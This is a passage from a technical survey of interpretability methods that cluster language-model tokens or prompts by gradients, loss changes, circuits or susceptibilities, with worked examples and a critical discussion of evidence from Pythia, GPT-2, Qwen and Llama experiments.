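Researchers have to find quanta in text before they can count them. One approach is to group tokens by the parameters a model relies on to predict them, in the hope that each group corresponds to one quantum. Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). A later method, POLCA, groups tokens by how their losses changed during training.

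### What similar gradients can mean

If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the tokens' gradients for that module's parameters will probably be similar, and their gradients for irrelevant modules should be near zero. Michaud and colleagues therefore use the similarity of two gradients as a rough measure of whether the model uses the same mechanism for both tokens.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, make a related argument about training. If many examples need a quantum the network lacks, and moving the parameters in a certain direction would build it, the gradients of these examples share a component along that direction. The shared components add up in the average gradient, while unrelated examples have no consistent effect along that direction. Strictly, this argument applies to quanta the network is still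 learning. QDG groups tokens the model already predicts well, and their gradients give only the direction that reduces the small remaining error.

Gradients can also be similar for other reasons. A standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Consider a weight matrix that multiplies a vector of activations a, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. If the matrix acts once on each example, the cosine similarity of the matrix's gradients on two examples is

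cos(δ₁, δ₂) · cos(a₁, a₂)

The first factor depends partly on which token comes next. At the model's output, the gradient equals the predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest over many tokens, the gradient is −0.05 for the correct token and close to zero for each of the others. Two such examples with the same correct token therefore have almost the same δ at the output, even if the token is a comma after "however" in one and a comma between a city and its country in the other. The activations still differ, which lowers the second factor, but part of the similarity comes from the output alone.

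Some parameters, such as those that affect the model's general confidence, also matter for nearly every token. They add a common component to all gradients, which makes unrelated tokens look related. Noise makes related tokens look unrelated. If two gradients share a signal but each also contains independent noise with four times the signal's squared length, their cosine similarity is only about 0.2.

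Examples that rely on the same mechanism can still have dissimilar gradients. Induction heads copy many different tokens in different contexts, so both factors in the formula can be small even though the same heads do the copying. In early experiments, QDG had trouble grouping such tokens together. This is a serious weakness because induction heads are the best-documented candidate for a quantum in language models.

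### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

QDG has six steps:

1. Choose tokens on which the model has a low loss.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss and write it as one long list of numbers.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Take the dot product of every pair of these normalised gradients, which gives their cosine similarity c.
5. Convert each cosine similarity into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.
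6. Apply spectral clustering to the table of angular similarities, with a number of clusters chosen in advance.

Spectral clustering builds a matrix from the similarities between tokens and uses its eigenvectors to give each token a few coordinates. Tokens that are similar to each other, and to the same other tokens, end up close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the tokens into the chosen number of clusters.

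For example, suppose that a model has three parameters and that four tokens have the following gradients:

| Token | Gradient | Length | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B | (8, 6, 0) | 10 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The pairs then have these similarities:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Angular similarity |
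|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and D | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B and D | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.50 |

With two clusters, the algorithm puts A with B and C with D. Token D also shares the second parameter with A and B, but the clusters don't show this overlap. QDG assigns each token to only one cluster, in effect treating every token as monogenic.

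### Clusters in small language models

Computing and comparing gradients takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens from the test portion of The Pile on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability of more than 90 per cent. They reasoned that there is no successful mechanism to find on tokens the model predicts badly, and that tokens with very low losses are more likely to be monogenic.

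They also removed many cases of copying by excluding any token that completed a three-token sequence found earlier in the same text. These cases were so common that they might have crowded out other skills. They used gradients for the attention and feed-forward layers, but not for the parameters that convert tokens to activations and back, which may carry more information about the input and output than about the computation in between.

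With 400 clusters, many groups had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences. The correct tokens in this group were different numbers, which is good evidence that gradients contain more than the identity of the output. In another, the model predicted line breaks in text with a limited line length, which requires keeping track of how long lines are. Researchers later studied this skill mechanistically in a larger model.

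In most clusters, however, the examples all had the same output token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these clusters by hand and judged that the examples in each usually also shared a reason for that token. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gave the simple examples of the "t" that completes "don't" and the comma after "however". These could be quanta in the theory's sense, since a quantum can be a single fact, but a table of common word sequences would produce the same predictions.

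There is no exact count of useful clusters. The paper describes many, but not all, as coherent. In the interview, Michaud loosely put the number of useful ones at "maybe" 200 and said that others were of low quality, partly because the algorithm has to assign every token to a cluster. A more reliable count would require people to judge clusters without knowing whether they came from QDG or from a simpler method, such as grouping by output token and the word before it.

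Michaud and colleagues also applied QDG to a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, with a looser loss limit of 1 bit. Some of the 400 clusters reflected stock phrases, such as "time" after "Once upon a". Others were more general, including one of commas after phrases such as "A few moments later" and one of nouns that had already appeared in the story, such as "door" and "wagon".

Gradients can also connect texts on different subjects. *GradientSpace* (2025) takes examples used to fine-tune a language model on instructions, drawn from finance, creative writing, mathematics and coding, and clusters them by their gradients. One cluster combined programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". Most of the other clusters had a vocabulary typical of one subject, so this is only modest evidence that gradients capture a shared procedure.

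### Cluster sizes and the scaling exponent

If each cluster contained the tokens that rely on one quantum, its size would indicate how often the model uses that quantum. Michaud and colleagues could then test the theory's central assumption that these frequencies follow a power law. The Pythia exponent α_N of 0.083 implies frequencies proportional to k^(−1.083), so a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

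The curve depends on the number of clusters, which the researcher has to choose. Too few clusters merge different quanta, and too many split one quantum into several. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew curves for many numbers of clusters and measured the slope of their envelope, the outer boundary of the curves together. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24.

They considered this compatible with the prediction because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. A range of 0.2 on either side gives slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, and so values of α_N from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 34 million times as many parameters if α_N were 0.04, and about 5 times as many if it were 0.44. Almost every parameter exponent reported for language models would pass this test, including the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. The expected slope is also uncertain, because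 the Pythia fit that includes a floor nearly doubles the exponent, which would move the expected slope to about −1.16.

#### Two tests with known answers

Michaud and colleagues tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the subtask frequencies themselves. They trained a network on 500 subtasks with α = 0.4 and applied QDG to 10,000 examples that the network had solved. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, so they contained information about the subtasks. But the slope of the envelope was about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, which would imply an α of 0.1 rather than 0.4.

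This error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between −1.24 and −1.08. If QDG made the Pythia slope too shallow by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.54, much further from the prediction. But the bias could differ for a language model, so the parity result is not a reliable correction.

The estimate of 0.2 comes from a simpler test without a neural network. This toy model has 1,000 subtasks, and the number of tokens in each falls as a power of its rank. Each subtask has an average gradient drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and each token's gradient is its subtask's average plus Gaussian noise. The researchers tried several numbers of dimensions and noise levels, and chose the setting whose curves looked most like those from Pythia. It had 1,000 dimensions and noise twice as large as the signal in each dimension.

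In that setting, two tokens from the same subtask have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, while the similarity between tokens from different subtasks varies around zero by about 0.03. This difference is easy to detect for a large subtask but not for one with a handful of tokens among thousands, so the algorithm may merge small subtasks or scatter their tokens. With a true slope of −1, half of the 1,000 subtasks have only one token each. The curves used for comparison had at most 500 clusters, so even a perfect algorithm would have had to merge many subtasks.

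The researchers then varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5. The envelope's slope changed with it, but with errors of around 0.2. This shows that the envelope can carry some information about the frequencies. The toy model is less useful for measuring uncertainty in language models, because real gradients also have shared components, overlapping skills and other structure that it leaves out.

#### Other ways to get a similar slope

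The envelope itself tends to produce slopes near −1. Suppose that the algorithm ignored the gradients and divided T tokens into K equal clusters. Each curve would be flat at height T/K and end at rank K. At rank r, the highest curve would be the one with K = r, at height T/r, so the envelope would have a slope of exactly −1. The slope is also −1 whenever the curves for different K have the same shape apart from their scale. This may help explain why the steep parity distribution gave a slope of only −1.1. The predicted slope of −1.08 is also very close to what a clustering with no information about quanta could produce.

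The frequencies of output tokens could also produce the power law. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a slope of about −1, and most QDG clusters involve a single output token. If the method mainly sorted examples by the next token and a few nearby words, cluster sizes could follow a power law even if the model had no discrete quanta.

The sample was also small for the ranks the researchers measured. If the model had learned 1,000 quanta with the predicted frequencies, a random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 12 examples of the 100th quantum and one of the 1,000th. Chance and a few misplaced tokens would strongly affect clusters this small.

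The choice of tokens also affects the cluster sizes. The theory is about use frequencies across all text, but QDG clusters only tokens that a small model predicts confidently, and it excludes many of the copying cases. If the selection keeps a share f_k of the examples that use quantum k, the cluster sizes are proportional to p_k · f_k. A fairly small trend in f_k could account for the whole gap between −1.08 and −1.24, since f_k would only have to be about 31 per cent lower at rank 1,000 than at rank 100. A trend in the other direction could hide a real disagreement. More text and more clusters would not remove this bias, so researchers would also need to estimate what the selection leaves out.

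The slope therefore gives the theory very little support. It fits the predicted frequencies, but it also fits most other scaling exponents and explanations that do not involve quanta. Michaud called the curve messy and the result very tentative. The individual clusters are more informative, since some show that tokens with different outputs can have similar gradients for an understandable reason.

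### Splitting a change in loss by direction

Another approach groups examples by how the model learned them. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tried this on a synthetic task with known skills. They trained a model 10 times, recorded the loss on each example at 120 points in each run, and clustered the examples by their 1,200 losses. The clusters matched the true skills with an accuracy of 61 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for clusters based on the trained model's internal representations.

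Whole loss curves are hard to interpret when an example needs several skills. Minniti and colleagues illustrate this with tasks that each combine two parity problems, one specific to the task and one shared by all tasks. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and otherwise it is 1. Before a network learns either parity, its best prediction is 1 with a probability of 75 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it knows the specific parity, it is certain of the answer half the time and has to guess the other half, so the loss is 0.5 bits. On one task, the network's loss paused near 0.5 bits before falling to zero. Clustering by the full curve could separate these tasks because the network learned their specific parities at different times, even though they all depend on the same shared parity.

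Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, designed POLCA to separate such contributions. The name stands for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. POLCA divides each change in a token's loss among directions in which the parameters moved. For a small movement Δθ between two saved versions of the model, the contribution of a direction b is approximately

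(b · g) × (b · Δθ)

Here g is the token's gradient and b has length 1. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the model moved along b. POLCA also corrects for curvature, but the correction made little difference in practice.

Suppose that a model moves by 0.1 along direction b₁ and by 0.2 along b₂, and that two tokens have the following slopes:

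| Token | Slope along b₁ | Slope along b₂ | Change from b₁ | Change from b₂ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 1 | −2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The loss falls by the same amount on tokens A and B, so their ordinary loss curves look alike. But movement along b₁ lowers the loss on A, while movement along b₂ lowers it on B.

A model with millions of parameters can move in millions of perpendicular directions, so Kangaslahti and colleagues choose a few dozen. At regular points in training, they add the direction in which the average loss curves most strongly, among those perpendicular to the ones they already have. They expect these directions to cover much of the model's movement. Some only reflect oscillation, so they discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.

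For each remaining direction, they add up a token's contributions over time to get a curve called the projected loss. They drop tokens whose projected loss rises and cluster the other curves with HDBSCAN, which can leave outliers unclustered. They repeat this separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups, as a polygenic token should.

### Carrying digits and English grammar

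Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits and used 50 directions. Two kinds of skill were known in advance: producing the digit in a particular place, and adding a 1 carried from the place to the right.

Clustering ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by place but failed to separate those with a carry from those without. In the best cluster, 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry. This is hardly better than chance, because about 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits receive a carry when the numbers are random. POLCA did much better, and the table compares it with the same procedure applied to individual parameters and to random directions.

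| What the clusters are based on | Highest share of carries in one cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes due to 50 individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Changes along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Changes along high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The best POLCA cluster contained about 74 per cent of the carry digits, not counting outliers. Trying 50 directions gives POLCA more chances than ordinary loss to find a good cluster, but luck cannot explain a result of 97 per cent, because each cluster had to contain at least 150 digits. Random directions also worked fairly well, so splitting the loss by direction seems to matter more for finding carries than which directions are used.

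The last column depends much more on that choice. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve bends most sharply, and call it hidden if it comes after the average loss has levelled off, at about step 1,000. They conclude that sudden learning continues even while the average loss is smooth. But even a gradual curve has a point where it bends most, so counting these points shows when curves bend, not how abruptly. A test of discreteness would also have to measure how long each change takes.

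Shared timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The second factor in the POLCA formula, the model's movement along b, is the same for every token. A sudden movement along b will therefore appear in the projected loss curve of every token whose loss has a slope in that direction. The tokens differ only in the size and sign of their slopes, and in how these change over time. The carry cluster is convincing because it matches an independently defined skill, not because its curves move together.

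For English, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that could be described in simple grammatical terms, using the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected losses moved one way for noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, as in "Paris, the capital", and the opposite way for a second kind of noun phrase that includes items in a list.

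When the researchers clustered the ordinary losses on the same text, they found only a simple skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens, and no breakthroughs after the earliest part of training. POLCA therefore separates patterns that ordinary loss curves mix together. It is harder to tell whether these patterns are skills because, unlike for addition, there was no known list of skills to check them against. A cluster qualified for a simple description if one or two parts of speech covered 70 per cent of its members at some position, and a random group might sometimes pass that test because nouns are so common. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

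### Final gradients and training histories

QDG and POLCA both use gradients on single tokens. QDG compares complete gradients in a finished model, which show how the remaining error depends on the parameters. POLCA follows gradients through training and multiplies them by the actual change in the model's parameters, so a parameter direction counts only if moving along it changed the loss. In the addition experiment, clusters based on squared gradients along the same directions, without this multiplication, contained at most 66 per cent carries. Squaring also removes the sign, so omitting the parameter change may not account for the whole difference from POLCA's clusters.

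The digit and carry groups also show the advantage of allowing more than one group per token. If a hundreds digit involves a carry, POLCA can group it with other hundreds digits along one direction and with other carries along another, whereas QDG would have to put it in a single group. However, QDG needs only a finished model, while POLCA needs many checkpoints from training and repeated curvature calculations. Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied POLCA only to small models.

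Both methods can merge quanta that a model always uses or learns together. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden drop in loss on a task may come from one reusable computation or from several learned at once. QDG and POLCA clusters also don't show how the model makes its predictions, so researchers have also tried grouping examples by the circuits the model uses on them.

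## Grouping examples by circuits and component responses

In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and co-authors made an early attempt to link clusters of examples to circuits. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team took clusters found with the gradient method of Michaud and colleagues, then looked for circuits behind them. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into simpler parts.

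That work still used gradients to group examples. Newer methods group them by the circuits themselves, or by how a model's components respond to each example. This also changes the usual way of studying circuits, in which researchers choose a task, find one circuit for it and interpret that circuit as the model's method. That approach assumes that the model handles every example of the task in the same way.

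### One circuit can mix two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** continue "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna".
- **Entity binding:** read which object is in which box, then name the object in a given box.
- **Addition:** continue "10 + 50 =" with "60".
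- **Sequence completion:** continue a repeated list of names.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. Each circuit is a set of edges, which are connections between model components such as attention heads. The standard procedure estimates an attribution score for every edge on every example, averages the scores over the examples, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. In most of the experiments, the circuit contained 5 per cent of all edges.

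To test a circuit, they ablated every edge outside it by replacing its activation with the activation from an altered prompt. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_empty from the model with everything ablated. If these values are 5 and 1, a circuit with a score of 4 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

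The table shows the results for Llama on addition and entity binding.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are almost useless on each other's task, so the model appears to use different mechanisms for the two. The circuit from the mixed examples works on both tasks, and someone who saw only its high faithfulness could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both. Of the mixed-example circuit's edges, 28 per cent are in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent are in the addition circuit only, 55 per cent are in the entity-binding circuit only, and 2 per cent are in neither.

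All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's edges. Yet it works equally well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges are therefore unnecessary, at least when the mixed circuit's other edges are present. This is a problem for methods that compare circuits edge by edge, because unnecessary edges count as much as important ones.

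### Different circuits within one task

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, for example by replacing people's names with "Person X" and "Person Y" or asking about a different position in a list of eight boxes. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested that circuit on 200 new prompts from other variants of the same task.

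Across the three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

Transfer between two circuits can be much better in one direction than the other. On Qwen prompts that ask about the eighth box, the first-box circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. But on first-box prompts, the eighth-box circuit did better than the first-box circuit. This could mean that the eighth-box circuit contains everything the model needs for the first box, or that two different mechanisms share some edges.

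The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence for separate mechanisms. Three compare names with letter labels, one pair in each model. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Some of the other failures to transfer were small. One exceeded the allowance for random variation by only 0.6 percentage points, and that allowance accounted for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuits.

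Edge overlap distinguishes variants less clearly. Rai and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 for one-way transfer and 0.54 for two-way transfer. Circuits found from separate halves of the same variant had a similarity of only 0.58, so an overlap of 0.55 is almost as high as the procedure gives when only the sample of prompts changes.

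### Clustering attribution scores

Averaging attribution scores over a whole dataset mixes mechanisms, so Rai and colleagues group the examples first and then find one circuit per group. For each example, their method, DCD-Cluster, marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total edge score, which gives a list of ones and zeros. Principal component analysis reduces this list from between tens of thousands and about a million entries to 20 coordinates. K-means, which QDG also uses, then groups the examples. The paper names Jaccard distance as the measure of similarity, but k-means on these coordinates normally uses straight-line distance.

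On mixtures of about 1,000 examples from two to four tasks, the method found 7 clusters in GPT-2, 7 in Qwen and 11 in Llama. Every cluster contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2, the circuits from sequence-completion clusters were faithful on new sequence-completion examples, but their faithfulness was close to zero on nearly all indirect-object examples. The indirect-object circuits showed the reverse. When the researchers divided the examples at random, every group mixed the tasks and its circuit worked on both.

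This is an easy test because the tasks differ in wording and often in the kind of answer. Sorting the prompts by vocabulary might also separate them. Variants of a single task are harder to tell apart. For these, the researchers had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule typically returned about 10 clusters for two or three variants.

With the number of clusters fixed, DCD-Cluster separated the variants in all seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. The share of examples in clusters dominated by one variant was 100 per cent for indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 per cent for entity binding, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. Four of the seven pairs also showed a clear division in faithfulness, with different cluster circuits working on different variants. But random groups did so in two, which makes this weak evidence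 with so few pairs. Where at least one circuit had transferred, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping.

The method can also separate examples that seem to share a mechanism. In some sequence-completion prompts, the last name alone determines the next one, while in others the model has to match two or more names. On Llama, prompts of the first kind formed their own cluster, making up 199 of its 200 examples, even though the circuits for all the sequence-completion variants transferred to each other. Either the clusters reflect a difference in the prompts that barely affects how the model solves them, or the transfer test is too coarse to detect a real difference.

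It remains unclear whether cluster circuits reproduce the model's behaviour better than a single task circuit. Rai and colleagues took the most faithful cluster circuit for each test example and averaged the results, but only to check that the circuits together covered the data. Choosing the best circuit after seeing the results gives even circuits from random groups an advantage. A fairer comparison would assign each new example to a cluster before testing any circuits on it, which they leave as an open problem. The gain might be small anyway, since the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding was already at least as faithful as the two separate ones. Separate circuits would mainly help researchers interpret each mechanism on its own.

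### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

DCD-Cluster forms a group of examples before it finds a circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a complete circuit for every prompt and then group the circuits. They use ACC++, their method for explaining why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score. Apart from a constant scale and some adjustments for particular architectures, the score is

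xᵀ Ω y = Σ σ_k · (x · u_k) · (v_k · y)

where x and y are the activations at the two tokens and Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. Earlier components can influence the head's attention by writing information along these directions, so each pair acts as a communication channel.

ACC++ estimates how much each combination of an earlier component and a direction contributes to the attention between two tokens. It removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed contributions become edges of the circuit. It then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads. In the experiments on English prompts, the threshold was 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head could attend to. This is 2.5 times the attention each token would get if the head spread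 it evenly. With 20 tokens, the threshold is 0.125.

The researchers compare circuits at three levels of detail. In GPT-2 Small, there are 156 possible nodes (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks), 10,296 possible edges between them, and 658,944 combinations of an edge with a direction. The level can determine whether two circuits look the same. Suppose that three prompts use the same heads A, B and C:

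| Prompt | Edges and directions | Distance from prompt 1 by nodes | By edges | By edges and directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to C along direction 1; B to C along direction 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | A to C along direction 3; B to C along direction 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | A to B along direction 1; B to C along direction 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The distances are 1 minus the Jaccard similarity. Comparing nodes puts all three prompts in one family, comparing edges separates the third, and the most detailed comparison separates all three. More detail is not always better, because one function may use several directions, so the most detailed comparison could split a single mechanism into several families.

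Franco and colleagues used the finest level to group indirect-object prompts with 15 different wordings and two name orders. They repeatedly merged the most similar circuits to form a tree, then cut it at a chosen height. In GPT-2 Small, this gave two families, one for prompts that mention the recipient first and one for prompts that mention the recipient second. Within each family, circuits did not clearly differ by wording. In Pythia-160M, there were many smaller families, divided by wording.

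To see how the two GPT-2 families differed, the researchers compared the most typical circuit in each. Both circuits used a head that copies the recipient's name to the output, but other heads sent it different information. Four heads marked the name as the second item in a pair when the recipient came second, whereas the signals reflected more general cues about parallel or repeated structure when the recipient came first. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. In a wider test, a model could use such descriptions to tell a signal's strongest examples from random ones for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

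On translated prompts, the multilingual model mGPT reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals between those components often differed by language. At the finest level of comparison, prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Comparing nodes alone would miss much of the grouping by language. Languages with more similar grammar also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between grammatical distance and circuit distance. This is weak evidence of a general pattern because it rests on six pairs drawn from only four languages.

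### Susceptibility: how components respond to more of the same data

A third approach does not trace circuits at all. Baker and co-authors introduced it in 2025 in a study of a language model with 3 million parameters. They asked how each component would respond if one example became slightly more common in the training data. For a component C and a token y that follows a text x, the susceptibility is

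χ_C(x, y) = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here w is the model's parameters, φ_C is a quantity tied to component C, ℓ_xy is the loss on the example, and L is the average loss. The covariance is over many versions of the model with parameters close to the trained values, and versions with lower L get more weight.

The formula follows from how this weighting changes with the data. Suppose a version's weight is proportional to e^(−κL), where κ is a constant. Making the example slightly more common changes the average loss from L to L + ε · (ℓ_xy − L), where ε is small. The average of φ_C then changes at a rate of −κ · Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L], which is κ times the susceptibility. A positive susceptibility therefore means that the average of φ_C would rise if the example became more common.

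Researchers estimate the covariance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained model, they repeatedly take a small training step, add random noise and pull the parameters back towards their starting values, recording φ_C and the losses as they go. Real estimates need many samples, but four are enough to show the calculation. If φ_C took the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 while ℓ_xy − L was 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the covariance would be −0.125 and the susceptibility 0.125.

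For each example, the susceptibilities of all attention heads form a vector. Baker and co-authors used these vectors to link repeated patterns in text to the heads of the induction circuit. Gordon and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M and computed vectors for 780,000 examples, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile. After standardising the vectors, they connected each example to its nearest neighbours in a graph.

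They then searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. If 100 of a group's 1,000 connections lead outside it, its conductance is 0.1. The search starts from one example, ranks the others by how closely they are connected to it, and cuts off the ranking where the resulting group has the lowest conductance. It then removes that group and starts again, so each example belongs to at most one cluster.

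The search found 510 clusters. Some of them separate uses of the same token:

| Token | Uses that fall into different clusters |
|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication; text formatting |
| Full stop | Decimal point; end of a statement |
| Opening bracket | Start of a function's arguments; start of a multiple-choice option |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

Other clusters join different tokens:

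| Tokens in one cluster | Where they occur |
|---|---|
| h, u, y, o, w | As variables after a multiplication sign |
| will, must, should, would | After the subject of a sentence |
| to, on, by, in | After passive verbs |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | As exponents |

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with modes, which are statistical patterns linking kinds of context to kinds of next token. An example's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar weights and therefore similar vectors.

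Two examples can also have similar vectors because the model does not distinguish the patterns behind them, or because different combinations of modes happen to produce the same response. The vector has only one number per attention head, while text contains a vast number of patterns. A cluster therefore shows that the heads respond similarly to a set of examples, but not that they carry out the same computation on them.

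### Ruling out a shared output or topic

Most QDG clusters involved a single output token, so a cluster with varied outputs is useful evidence. One such cluster contains the variables h, u, y, o and w, but they all follow a multiplication sign, so a table of common token pairs would group them too. Likewise, the two kinds of opening bracket occur in different kinds of text, so the model could separate them by topic. A convincing test would keep the output, the neighbouring tokens and the topic the same and vary only the reason for the prediction.

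The indirect-object prompts come closest to this. They can use the same names and wording in a different order, and the answer is always a name from the prompt. Topic cannot explain why GPT-2's circuits divide by name order. The output token cannot explain it either, because the names vary within each family. The division could still reflect the positions of the names more than how the model chooses one, so the difference in signals to the copying head is important.

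The evidence for susceptibility clusters is less direct. Gordon and colleagues judged that most clusters in a random sample of 30 had a single theme covering more than 90 per cent of their examples. About half of all the clusters matched a sparse-autoencoder feature in a larger model. Examples from the same cluster stayed close together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups did not. These checks show that the clusters are more than noise in one model. But a cluster could pass all of them because its examples share an output token, even if they don't share a mechanism.

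Ablation is a stronger test because it changes the model. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, removing signals ACC++ selected affected performance on indirect-object prompts much more than removing random signals did. This is evidence that the traced signals affect performance, but not that the division into families is correct. To test a family, researchers could remove the signals typical of it and check whether performance falls on new prompts from that family and stays the same on others. A similar experiment could remove the heads that respond most strongly to a susceptibility cluster. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests come closest to this kind of test, because they ablate everything outside a circuit and measure the result on held-out prompts from each variant.

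### Stability across methods

The number of groups depends heavily on the clustering method, so it is not a reliable count of mechanisms. On the mixtures of tasks, four versions of DCD-Cluster found 6 to 12 clusters in GPT-2 and 7 to 13 in Qwen. Franco and colleagues' families depend on where they cut the tree and on the attention threshold. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to their settings made little difference, but their method found only 241 to 358 clusters in larger Pythia models, compared with 510 in the smallest. This probably does not mean that larger models respond to fewer patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in larger models and that responding to more patterns could blur the clusters.

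The accuracy of attribution scores also depends on how researchers estimate them. Rai and colleagues' main method, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between the altered prompt and the original one. All 69 of its circuits for single variants had a faithfulness above 0.3 on new prompts of the same variant, with a median of 0.90. EAP, which needs less compute, skips this averaging. Of its 59 circuits, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3, including four at zero or below. Clustering examples by scores like EAP's would group them by estimation errors as well as by mechanism.

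EAP also changed the result for addition and entity binding on Llama. The circuit from mixed examples scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition. Ablating each edge directly avoids gradient estimates but requires a separate run of the model for each edge. Rai and colleagues could do this only on GPT-2, where the results confirmed that a circuit from mixed examples can work on two tasks.

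A grouping has stronger support when methods with different weaknesses agree on it than when only one method finds it. Dividing GPT-2's prompts by name order has some of this support, because DCD-Cluster also put most prompts with the recipient first in one cluster and most with the recipient second in another. On Qwen and Llama, DCD-Cluster put both orders in the same cluster.

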